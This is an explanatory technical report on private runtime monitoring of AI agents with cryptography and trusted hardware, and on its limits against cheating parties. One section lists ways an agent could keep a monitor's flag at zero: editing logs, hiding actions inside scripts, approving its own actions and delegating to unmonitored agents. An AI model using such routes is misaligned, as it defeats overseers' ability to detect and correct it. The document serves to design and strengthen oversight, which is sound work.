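The Monitor can't refute a liveness property, even when the trace contains all the relevant events. It can confirm that "the door eventually opens" once the door has opened, but it can't confirm that every private read is eventually followed by an approval, because the agent may always read another file that nobody approves. A correct flag for either rule would always be 0, so it would carry no information.

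Adding data to σ[r] lets the Monitor check more, but it also lets a secret rule extract more. If σ[r] contains only the bits *read*, *approve* and *send*, even the most intrusive rule can't reveal a private file's name or contents. If the agent's owner adds file names, the Monitor can apply stricter rules to medical records than to meeting notes, but a secret rule could then reveal the names. Because the rule is secret, the owner doesn't know which data it needs, which makes it harder to leave out unnecessary data.

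## When a party cheats or reports false outputs

Suppose the agent in the earlier example sends its forbidden message in round 3, and its owner wants the flag to stay at 0. The owner could break the protocol by garbling a different circuit from the agreed one. It could also follow the protocol but enter 000 instead of 001 as the agent's output.

Cryptographic techniques can prevent or detect a false circuit, but they add overhead. Even a protocol that is secure against malicious parties can't stop the System from sending false data. The definition of security compares the protocol with an ideal setting, where the trusted third party also has to accept whatever σ[r] the System sends. If the System falsely reports 000, meaning that the agent did nothing, the messages look the same as for a true report, so only evidence from outside the protocol can show whether the report is true.

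### What a dishonest party could do

In the Open Specification Protocol, a dishonest System can put the flag label marked 0 in all four rows of the flag gate's table, so that the Monitor reads 0 whatever the flag's true value. The Monitor can't detect this because these tables, like the simulator's fake tables in the privacy proof, are hard to distinguish from real ones.

Faking the flag gate gains the System little if the rule is public, because the System can work out an output that passes and enter that instead. When the rule is secret, the System would have to guess which false output passes, but it can still fake the flag gate because the Hidden Specification Protocol always numbers that gate last. Protection against false circuits is therefore most valuable when the rule is secret.

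A dishonest System can also try to learn the Monitor's secrets. Suppose the rule is public but contains a secret message limit, stored in the starting state. The System can garble a circuit that outputs the first bit of that limit as its flag. If the Monitor replies "proceed", the bit is 0, and the System can try the next bit in the next round. If the Monitor replies "terminate", the bit is 1, but the System now has a violation on its record.

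In the Hidden Specification Protocol, a dishonest Monitor can exploit the group elements it picks for the wires. The toy example modulo 23 showed how it could compare two wires if it knew how their elements were related. Henzinger and colleagues don't describe such an attack, but a general version follows from the steps of their protocol:

1. The Monitor picks one element h and a secret exponent x_j for each wire j. It sends the System g_j = h^(x_j) instead of an independent random element.
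2. If wire j carries the bit b, the Monitor gets the label g_j^(α_b), which equals h^(x_j · α_b).
3. The Monitor raises this label to the power 1/x_j, worked out modulo q, and gets h^(α_b).
4. The result depends only on the bit, so the wires fall into two groups. The Monitor knows the starting state, which tells it which group stands for 1.

For the 10-door building, reading all 640 bits of the output this way takes 640 exponentiations, or about 0.2 seconds per round. The System can't detect the attack, because the elements it receives still look random. The security theorem doesn't rule out the attack, because it assumes that the Monitor picks random elements as instructed. One fix that takes little computation would be to derive the elements by hashing a public text. The System could then check them by repeating the calculation, and nobody would know the exponents.

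The private search for bugs also relies on an honest Monitor. The Monitor supplies the random direction for each new test, because drawing it inside the secure computation would be slower. Koll and colleagues assume that the Monitor won't manipulate the direction to learn more than it should. The Monitor could also spoil the search by always supplying the same direction. Every test would then lie on one line through the space of inputs, and the search would miss any bug off that line.

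When three computers share the Monitor's work, one dishonest computer can change the verdict without being able to read any of the data. In the earlier example modulo 11, the computers' results of 5, 1 and 7 combined to give a product of 8 dollars. If computer 3 uses 1 instead of 7, the product becomes 3 · 5 − 3 · 1 + 1 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, so an 8-dollar purchase counts as 2 dollars. The other computers can't detect the change, because any three values fit some parabola.

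### Commitments and authenticated shares

Karimi and colleagues suggest two defences for the split Monitor. One is to make each computer commit to its shares before any computer reveals its own. Suppose the computers hold 0, 1 and 0 as shares of a flag of 1. Without commitments, computer 3 could wait until it had seen the other two shares, then choose its own to make the flag either 0 or 1. Committing first prevents this because computer 3 must fix its share before it sees the others.

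A common form is the Pedersen commitment, g^v · h^r, where v is the value and r is a random number. It reveals nothing about v, because for every possible value there is some r that gives the same commitment. To switch to another value later, the computer would need to know which power of g equals h. The parties therefore have to choose g and h so that nobody knows this exponent, as with the elements for the wires.

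A computer that has committed can still flip its share blindly, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Authenticated shares make such changes detectable. The computers hold shares of a secret key, and for every value they also hold shares of a *tag*, which is the key times the value. For example, a key of 7 and a value of 4 give a tag of 28, which is 6 modulo 11. A computer that lowers the value by 1 would have to lower the tag by 7 to match, but it doesn't know the key. It could guess correctly about one time in 11 here, but in the 128-bit field used in the experiments the chance is about 2^(−128).

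Tags at least double the number of shares, and the computers also need a tag for every product. Karimi and colleagues don't measure this overhead. The full version of MASCOT, the protocol behind the newer robustness monitor, includes such tags, but Koll and colleagues used a semi-honest version without them. They estimate about 4 kilobytes of communication for each triple. Authenticated triples usually need several times as much communication, so the 4.2 gigabytes of prepared data for a check of 250 samples would probably grow to well over 10 gigabytes.

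The classic defence for garbled circuits is *cut-and-choose*. The System garbles many copies of the circuit, and the Monitor has it open a random selection, then evaluates the rest. Efficient versions need about 40 copies to reduce the chance of successful cheating to 2^(−40). For the secret rule about 10 doors, that would raise the time per round from 19 seconds to about 13 minutes. Newer methods need less work, but no monitoring protocol seems to use them yet.

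### Catching a cheat some of the time

Henzinger and colleagues expect full protection against malicious parties to add a lot of overhead. As a compromise, they suggest covert security, which Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced in 2007. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) argues that catching one deviation in ten can be enough in many political, social and business settings.

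The System could commit to its garbled circuit in each round, and the Monitor could, with a probability of 10 per cent, ask to inspect it. After an inspection, the System would garble a new circuit for the real check. This would add only about 11 per cent to the garbling work, but the parties could no longer send just one message per round. If the inspections are independent, the chance of catching a System that cheats in k rounds is 1 − 0.9^k.

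| Rounds with cheating | Caught, at 10% per round | Caught, at 5% per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 25 | 93% | 72% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% |

Henzinger and colleagues point out that the probability of detection approaches 1 over repeated rounds. But this only helps against a System that has to cheat repeatedly. To hide a single forbidden message, the agent's owner could garble one false circuit that also resets the state and behave honestly from then on, with a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection.

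The penalty therefore has to make up for the low chance of getting caught. If hiding a violation is worth a million dollars to a bank and the regulator catches one attempt in ten, the fine has to exceed nine million dollars to make cheating unprofitable. The regulator also needs proof, because otherwise the bank can deny the accusation. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) notes that ordinary covert protocols don't let participants convince a third party of who was dishonest. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi added this ability in 2012 and called it *public verifiability*. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), it lets the honest party produce a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check, without revealing any of its own private data.

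*MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) combines this with committed inputs, so a party must use the value it committed to. The basic construction halves the probability of detection, which is why the table also shows 5 per cent. A variant restores the full probability.

Adding inspections to the existing monitoring protocols would take some redesign, because the circuits share labels from round to round. If the System opened the circuit for round 5, the Monitor would see both labels for each state bit. The Monitor already holds one label of each pair from round 4, so it could read the whole specification state. The System would need separate state labels for any circuit it might have to open, and a way to link them to the old labels that the System couldn't abuse. The protocol of Liu and colleagues is already secure against covert parties, but it avoids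 this problem only because it has no hidden state to carry over.

### Linking the outputs to what really happened

None of these defences would have exposed the English ambulance services that started the clock late or changed a call's urgency afterwards, because their records were false before any protocol could use them.

To detect false data, the Monitor needs some link between σ[r] and the event it describes. Four methods can provide part of this link.

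| Method | What it proves | What the Monitor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | A certain device recorded these events | The device, its key and that no event bypasses it |
| Commitment checked later | The System hasn't changed its report since | The records used for comparison |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The output follows from a committed program and its inputs | That the program and inputs are the real ones |
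| Attestation | Which code the hardware loaded | The chip maker, the machine's host and the code |

A signed log works best when the device that carries out an action also records it. In the agent example, the mail server could sign a record of every message it sends. If the records are numbered in order, the owner can't leave one out without creating a gap. For ambulances, the telephone network could sign the time of each call, which would show if the clock started late. But the mail server doesn't record files that the agent uploads to a website, so each type of action needs its own signer.

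Signing a record takes well under a millisecond. Checking it privately takes much longer, because the secure computation has to confirm that σ[r] matches the signed record. Otherwise the owner could keep an accurate log but enter something else into the computation. Even computing a standard hash such as SHA-256 once takes more than 100,000 gates. That would add roughly a second per round to the Open Specification Protocol, but more than four minutes to the Hidden Specification Protocol.

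Commitments require fewer resources. The System publishes a commitment to σ[r] in every round, which takes about 32 bytes, and an inspector later picks some rounds for the System to open. This would have stopped the ambulance services from changing a call's urgency afterwards, but not from starting the clock late. The inspector also needs independent records to compare with the opened data, and sees the private data for every round the System opens.

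A small sample can easily miss rare false reports. If the System falsifies 10 of 1,000 rounds and the inspector opens 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is about 40 per cent. If only one round were false, the inspector would have to open 900 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it, which would leave little privacy.

The System can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular program produces σ[r] from particular inputs, without revealing the program or the inputs. This rules out a false result from true inputs. But proving a computation usually takes thousands of times as much work as running it, so a proof in every round is practical only for small programs or long rounds.

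### Proving a property of a secret program in advance

Another option is to prove a property of the program once, before it runs. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can do this without revealing the program. The proof covers every possible run and can include liveness properties, which a runtime monitor can't refute.

Suppose a secret program tries to connect to a server at most three times, and its owner wants to prove that the program won't wait forever. The program has four states: waiting with 3, 2 or 1 tries left, and finished. The owner publishes a *ranking function*, which assigns a number to each state. Here it assigns the number of tries left to each waiting state, and 0 to the finished state. If every step from a waiting state lowers this number, the program can't keep waiting forever.

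1. Both parties list all conceivable steps that would break this condition. Of the 16 possible steps between the four states, there are six: staying in one of the three waiting states, or moving to a waiting state with more tries left.
2. The owner turns its program into a secret polynomial, whose value is 1 at every step the program can take and 0 at every other step. It sends the other party a commitment to this polynomial.
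3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the polynomial is 0 at all six forbidden steps.

The proof is only two group elements, however large the program is. But the number of conceivable steps grows with the square of the number of states, so Berrang and colleagues also developed a method for larger programs. This method describes a program by linear inequalities, and the owner proves that no forbidden step satisfies them. For example, x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 5 can't both be true, because adding x ≤ 3 and −x ≤ −5 gives 0 ≤ −2. For each condition, the owner shows in zero knowledge that it knows a combination of its secret inequalities and the public ones that gives such a contradiction.

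Berrang and colleagues tested both methods on a machine with 32 virtual processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. Each cell gives the times for preparation, proving and checking the proof.

| Program | States | Listing all steps | Using inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with retries | About 800 | 69 s, 6 s, 0.6 s | 4 s, 1 min, 10 s |
| Network address request, small | About 3,600 | 34 min, 1 min, 38 s | 47 s, 25 min, 3 min |
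| Network address request, large | About 2 million | Over 2 hours for preparation alone | 47 s, 25 min, 3 min |
| Scheduler for five processes | About 1,200 | 33 min, 12 s, 3 s | 15 min, then out of memory |

With inequalities, the time depends on the number of conditions, not the number of states. Both versions of the address request have 2,847 conditions, and the scheduler has 38,427. Half an hour is long compared with a round of monitoring, but the owner needs a new proof only when it changes the program.

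Unlike most of the monitoring protocols, the proof protects against a malicious owner. An owner has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement about the committed program. The method of listing all steps also needs an honest setup in which nobody keeps a certain secret number, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs.

The published ranking function can reveal part of the secret. In the researchers' version of the connection example, it shows that the program gives up after three attempts. Berrang and colleagues warn that in the worst case a rule or ranking function could determine the whole program, and they leave this problem open.

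A proof about a committed program also doesn't show that the system runs that program. A metro company could prove that its official door controller is safe and then install a different one. The Monitor would still need a reason to believe that the trains run the committed code.

### Trusted hardware

Attestation is meant to supply that reason. Some processors encrypt the memory of a program or virtual machine so that the operator of the computer can't read or change it. On request, the processor signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the code it has loaded. The Monitor compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of code it has inspected.

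For private monitoring, the System could use such a protected machine to run the code that records σ[r] and garbles the circuits. If the hardware works and the code is correct, the System has to follow the protocol and can't change the recorded outputs. It can still feed the code false readings, for example by unplugging a sensor.

If both parties trust the hardware this much, it could also replace the cryptography. A protected machine could take the System's outputs and the Monitor's rule and return only the flag, like the trusted third party in the ideal setting. But keeping the cryptographic protocol would limit the damage if the chip's protections were broken. The System could then report false outputs, but the Monitor still wouldn't see the true ones, and the System wouldn't see the rule.

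Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, combine trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs. They consider an analyst who works with someone else's sensitive data and wants to keep the analysis code secret. Ordinary attestation covers only the code present at the start, so it misses the commands the analyst enters later. In their design, an attested program carries out every operation on the data, commits to a record of these operations and proves in zero knowledge that the record complies with the agreed policy. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the record.

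This comes close to what a private monitor needs, since the hardware authenticates the trace and the proof keeps it secret. Bing and colleagues report that it slows fine-tuning of a language model by less than 5 per cent and data analysis by less than 17 per cent. However, the auditor has to trust the hardware, and attacks in 2025 and 2026 showed several ways that trust can fail.

Researchers disclosed two practical physical attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks place a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Attackers use these repetitions to extract secrets. Only a change to the processor's encryption hardware would remove the weakness.

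The attacker has to install the device by hand, so machines in guarded data centres are safer. Guards offer little protection if the System runs its own machines, because the party with a motive to cheat then has physical access to them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of the main technologies, states that the technology's security model assumes whoever physically hosts the machine will not attack the chip. A regulator should therefore be wary of attestations from a bank's own server room, and could insist that the bank rent machines from an independent cloud provider. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that the security models should include physical attacks.

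Guards don't help against every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract, using software alone, the secret from which the attestation keys of AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors are derived. AMD had derived a separate key for each firmware version so that an outdated machine couldn't pass as an updated one. Someone with the secret should be able to sign false statements about both the firmware and the code. A Monitor would have to reject all processors of this generation, even those that report the latest update.

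Most of the trouble in practice seems to come from the software around the chip. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews recent incidents at companies that run AI models on trusted hardware to keep customers' prompts private. At Phala, attackers breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but one of the protected code's control functions could run code sent from outside, and the company had never set a password for it. In November 2026, an attacker reached such a function through a second bug and ran malicious code. The attestation had correctly identified the software but did not establish that it was safe.

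Inspecting the code beforehand doesn't always reveal its flaws. Volunteers had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July and noticed the missing password in August, but not the two steps the attacker used. In a third service, Venice, the key for encrypting the answers travelled outside the protected channel, so an insider could have replaced it and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this.

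## Applying the method to AI models and agents

An AI agent affects the outside world mainly through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software such as a mail server or a payment service. Each call has a name and arguments that software can record as bits, so tool calls can serve as the observable output. The System could be the model's developer or a company that deploys it, and the Monitor could be a regulator, an outside evaluator or a customer.

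| System | Monitor | Observable output | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that deploys an agent | Financial regulator | Payments and approvals | No payment above a limit without approval |
| AI developer | Outside evaluator | Actions of agents inside the company | No change to security settings without a second person's approval |
| Vendor of an agent | Customer | Files opened and messages sent | No outside message after opening a customer's file |
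| Chatbot company | Regulator | A harm score for each reply | At most five high scores a day |

Nobody seems to have tried a private monitoring protocol on a large AI model. Henzinger and colleagues list self-driving cars among the possible uses, and Koll and colleagues mention red-teaming, but both groups ran their tests on other kinds of system. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) similarly aims to let auditors verify an agent's behaviour without exposing private data, by isolating the agent's computation and keeping a record of who did what.

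The parties would first have to decide how long a round lasts. If every tool call starts a new round, the Monitor learns how many calls the agent makes and when, even if every flag is 0. A fixed schedule hides this. For example, the System could report once a second and send all zeros when nothing has happened, but a call might then have to wait for the next round.

### Temporal rules for language-model agents

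Since 2025, several groups have written rules for agents that closely resemble the specifications used in runtime verification. Their checkers read every tool call unencrypted, so they offer no privacy, but the work shows which rules are useful and how agents behave under them. *AgentSpec* (2025), an early example, introduced a language in which organisations write their own safety rules, which software enforces while the agent runs.

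Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, added rules about the order of actions. For example, a customer service agent must identify a user before it opens an order. Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still tried to send a refund to a PayPal account when a simulated customer insisted. The researchers' system, Agent-C, translates the rules into logical formulas and checks each proposed tool call against the calls so far. If a call would break a rule, the model has to generate a different call. Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks.

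In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) turn each rule into a finite automaton that reads one action at a time. Counters outside the automaton track quantities such as the number of calls. This is almost the form that the private protocols need, since the automaton's state and the counters together make up the specification state. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo tested their system, ContrAgent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer service tasks in seven fields. The written procedures forbade some of the tasks.

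| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

In a separate test, each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan before it acts. A program verifier checks the plan against the rules, and a runtime monitor then blocks any call that would break them. On 207 tasks with four models, the agents complied with the rules in 100 per cent of cases, compared with at most 93 per cent under other methods. Their task completion rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than under the best alternative, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

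The perfect compliance scores are unsurprising because the researchers measured compliance with the same rules that the monitor enforced. A working monitor should score 100 per cent whatever the model does. The scores do not show that the rules cover everything that matters. In the study by He and colleagues, people compared the rules with the written policy clause by clause. The finding that strict rules did not make the agents less useful is more informative than the scores.

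That result may not carry over to secret rules, because these systems help the agent recover. When ContrAgent rejects a refund, for example, it can tell the agent to check the policy first. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of its plan. A Monitor with a secret rule can only reply "proceed" or "terminate", which doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. With a public rule, the agent's owner could run an ordinary checker to correct the agent and use the private protocol only to prove the result to the Monitor.

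A single flag can also be hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer service conversations against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 reliably completed 25 to 60 per cent of the tasks, depending on the field, but none reliably without breaking a rule. However, 97 to 99 per cent of its successful runs broke the same minor rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. One flag for all 37 rules would have been raised on almost every successful run, without showing the Monitor that most of them broke this rule. A separate flag for each rule would solve this problem but reveal more about each run.

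Unlike metros and hospitals, agents have sessions that end. This lets ContrAgent check liveness properties, such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", at the end of a session. A private protocol could do the same if the System added a bit to its output to mark the last round.

### Which rules fit into a small circuit

Rules about order, rates, spending and approvals need only a few bits of data and little memory, while rules about the content of a text need far more. The table gives rough estimates for circuits made of NAND gates. The last column assumes 3 milliseconds per gate, about what Henzinger and colleagues measured for secret rules with a 1,024-bit prime.

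| Rule | Output per round | NAND gates | Time per round with a secret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message after a private read without approval | 3 bits | 8 | 0.02 seconds |
| At most 500 messages a day | 2 bits | 150 | 0.5 seconds |
| Total spending below a limit | 32 bits | 400 | 1 second |
| No cancellation without an earlier check of the same reservation | About 35 bits | 5,000 | 15 seconds |
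| No message with a certain 20-character phrase | 8,000 bits | 300,000 | 15 minutes |
| No message that a small neural network considers harmful | About 2,000 bits | 10^13 | 1,000 years |

The rule about reservations is adapted from an airline policy that He and colleagues use. Their logical formula can refer to any earlier call, but a circuit has a fixed amount of memory, so the estimate assumes that the circuit stores the last 16 reservations the agent checked. If the agent cancelled a reservation it had checked before those, the Monitor would get a false alarm.

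Agents often take several seconds per step, so a Monitor could check the first three rules in time even if they were secret. If the rule is public, garbling takes only a few hashes per gate, and even the reservation rule should take less than a tenth of a second. A secret rule with 100,000 gates would take about five minutes per round, which is too slow for an agent waiting to act.

The phrase search assumes messages of 1,000 characters. It is slow, and the agent can easily evade it by expressing the same idea in other words. ContrAgent has a similar limitation. When Xiao and colleagues tested it on 571 recorded conversations, it found 87 per cent of the unsafe ones. They describe those it missed as "semantic rather than procedural".

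They also tested ContrAgent on recorded *prompt injection* attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In 82 per cent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. In some of these, the harm was in the agent's written reply. In the other 18 per cent, the attacker got the agent to make a harmful call whose arguments all looked legitimate.

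### A neural classifier inside the check

To judge the meaning of a text, developers usually use another neural network. The last row of the table assumes a classifier the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards. It has about 85 million weights in its main layers. Suppose a message has 128 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The classifier multiplies each token's data by each weight, so it needs

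85 million × 128 ≈ 11 billion multiplications.

With 8-bit numbers, one multiplication and the addition that follows take very roughly 1,000 NAND gates. The classifier therefore needs about 10^13 gates, not counting its other operations. At 3 milliseconds per gate, the check would take about 1,000 years. A network with only a million multiplications would still take over a month.

The Monitor could save time by revealing the network's structure and keeping only the weights secret. The weights would then be part of the starting state μ[1] in the Open Specification Protocol. At 8 microseconds per gate, one check would take about three years, and the message would be larger than a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

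Splitting the Monitor among three computers would help much more, because they can multiply numbers directly. Karimi and colleagues list 819,800 multiplication triples for a round that took 0.176 seconds in their largest geofence test. At that rate, 11 billion multiplications would take about 40 minutes. A program tailored to neural networks could be faster still, because they mostly compute long sums of products. With Shamir sharing, each computer can add up its own products before exchanging messages, so a sum of 768 products needs one exchange instead of 768. At 10 nanoseconds per multiplication, the local arithmetic would take about two minutes on a single processor core.

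Researchers have also developed protocols for *private inference*, in which one party has a text, another has a neural network, and neither shows its data to the other. This matches a System with a private message and a Monitor with a secret classifier. *SharedRequest* (2026) reviews several such protocols and concludes that the large amounts of computation and communication they require limit their use in practice. One of them, NEXUS, uses only homomorphic encryption. Its developers reported in 2024 that a BERT-size model took about 37 seconds with graphics processors. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines homomorphic encryption with secure two-party computation. It is 1.3 to 9.8 times faster than earlier combinations of the two, and 1.9 to 3.5 times faster on BERT-base than systems that use homomorphic encryption alone.

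These protocols could check an occasional short message, but practical monitors are much larger than the classifier above. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. *SecMoE* (2026) notes that research on private inference has relied on basic models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than the models people use. A classifier with 8 billion weights that read 1,000 tokens would need about 700 times as many multiplications as the one above. If the running time grew in proportion, it would rise from 37 seconds to more than seven hours.

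Some shortcuts that make private inference faster could weaken a safety check. According to *SharedRequest*, some protocols replace parts of the network with simpler approximations, and one, BOLT, drops words to save time. Zhu and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy, but they tested ordinary language tasks, where nobody was trying to fool the classifier. An agent or its user might phrase a harmful message so that the private classifier misses it, even though the original would have caught it.

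The Monitor must also be able to read the verdict, but in an ordinary private inference service, the person who supplied the text gets the result. In protocols that use only homomorphic encryption, this causes the same problem as in Banno and colleagues' design, where only the System can decrypt the verdict.

### Letting the System run the classifier

The System could instead run an agreed classifier on its own messages and enter only the resulting scores into the private check. Suppose each message gets a score from 0 to 255, and the Monitor wants to know whether more than five messages in a day scored above a secret threshold. This rule needs only about 120 gates, so a round would take less than half a second. A prying Monitor could learn only the scores, not the text.

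But the Monitor then has to trust the System to score the real messages with the agreed classifier. Zero-knowledge proofs or attestation could provide part of the evidence that it does. The System also has its own copy of the classifier, so it can test each message and rewrite it until the score is low enough. A secret threshold makes this harder, but the System can still aim for a very low score.

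Spot checks with private inference could catch some false scores. The System would commit to every message, and the Monitor would then pick a few at random and run them through its own secret classifier. At 37 seconds each, checking 1 per cent of 100,000 short messages a day would take one machine about ten hours. Nobody seems to have implemented such checks.

### Actions without reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that overseers can search this text for signs of an intention to misbehave, although the method is imperfect and may not last. For example, an agent that opens a payroll file and then connects to an outside website may be looking up a tax rate or planning to upload the file. Its tool calls could be identical in both cases until the upload, but its reasoning might reveal the plan earlier.

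*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read an agent's reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions. Even a weak monitor of a strong agent improves when it can read the reasoning. A private monitor that checks only tool calls lacks this advantage. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

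The observable output could include evidence from the reasoning. For example, the System could run a classifier on the reasoning and enter its score into the check along with the tool calls. This may appeal to AI companies that treat their models' raw reasoning as a trade secret. But the score would have the same weaknesses as a score for messages, and the Monitor could not read the passage that caused an alarm.

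### An agent that can change its own records

The semi-honest assumption treats the System as a single party. But when the System runs an AI agent, the company may follow the protocol while the agent works around it. AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and cites recent incidents, including one in its own tests, in which systems did not.

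An agent would not need to break any cryptography to keep the flag at 0. Depending on its access, it could:

- delete or edit entries in the log before the System reports them
- write a script that sends 100 messages, so that the log shows only one call to run a script
- click the approval button itself, if it can control a browser where a person is logged in
- ask another agent, which nobody monitors, to send the message

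The company can make this harder by keeping signed logs on machines the agent has no password for, and by requiring approvals to be made with a key on a person's phone. Agent-C and ContrAgent both check calls between the model and its tools. This is a good place to record the calls, but they can check a script only as text unless something else records what the script does.

A secret rule may help against an agent that would otherwise plan around it. But if the company trains the model on the flags, it may learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour the rule was meant to prevent. Covert security depends on the threat of a fine. That threat gives the company an incentive to protect its logs, but there is little reason to expect it to deter the agent.

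### How much access auditors need

Several recent proposals would have outsiders assess AI systems. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, described these proposals in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Some call for independent audits of particular uses of AI, or for private organisations to certify models. Others would have a government body approve models before release, or place outside assessors within AI companies.

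Trade secrecy is one of the main obstacles to outside evaluation of AI systems. Even with a non-disclosure agreement, a developer may not want an evaluator to see its prompts, its internal tools or its customers' conversations. An evaluator that worked with several AI companies would also be an attractive target for hackers. Private monitoring would let a regulator continuously check compliance with narrow rules without collecting this material, which would give companies less reason to refuse monitoring.

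Critics of limited access can point out that a flag covers only what somebody thought to check in advance. CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Private monitoring could have the same problem. A company might advertise a year without flagged violations of a rule that covered only a small part of what its agents did.

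monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose much fuller access. Independent evaluators would work inside the developer and test its claims about safety. One claim is that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents internally. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent that had started running without permission. A private verdict could not establish either of these, because an agent that nobody had connected to the monitoring system would contribute nothing to the trace. An evaluator inside the company could look for such agents, or stage an incident to see whether the monitors noticed. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

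Auditors also need different information at different times. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. A one-bit verdict is useful mainly for monitoring. A flag of 1 gives an investigator only a starting point, because they still have to find out what the agent did, why, and whether other agents might do the same.

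The two kinds of access can work together. The System could commit to its full records in every round, including the reasoning, and agree to open the relevant part to an investigator if the flag is raised. Most of the data would then stay private most of the time. The contract or law would have to specify in advance which records the System must open and how soon, because a company has the strongest reason to claim that the evidence is a trade secret when its agent has just broken a rule.
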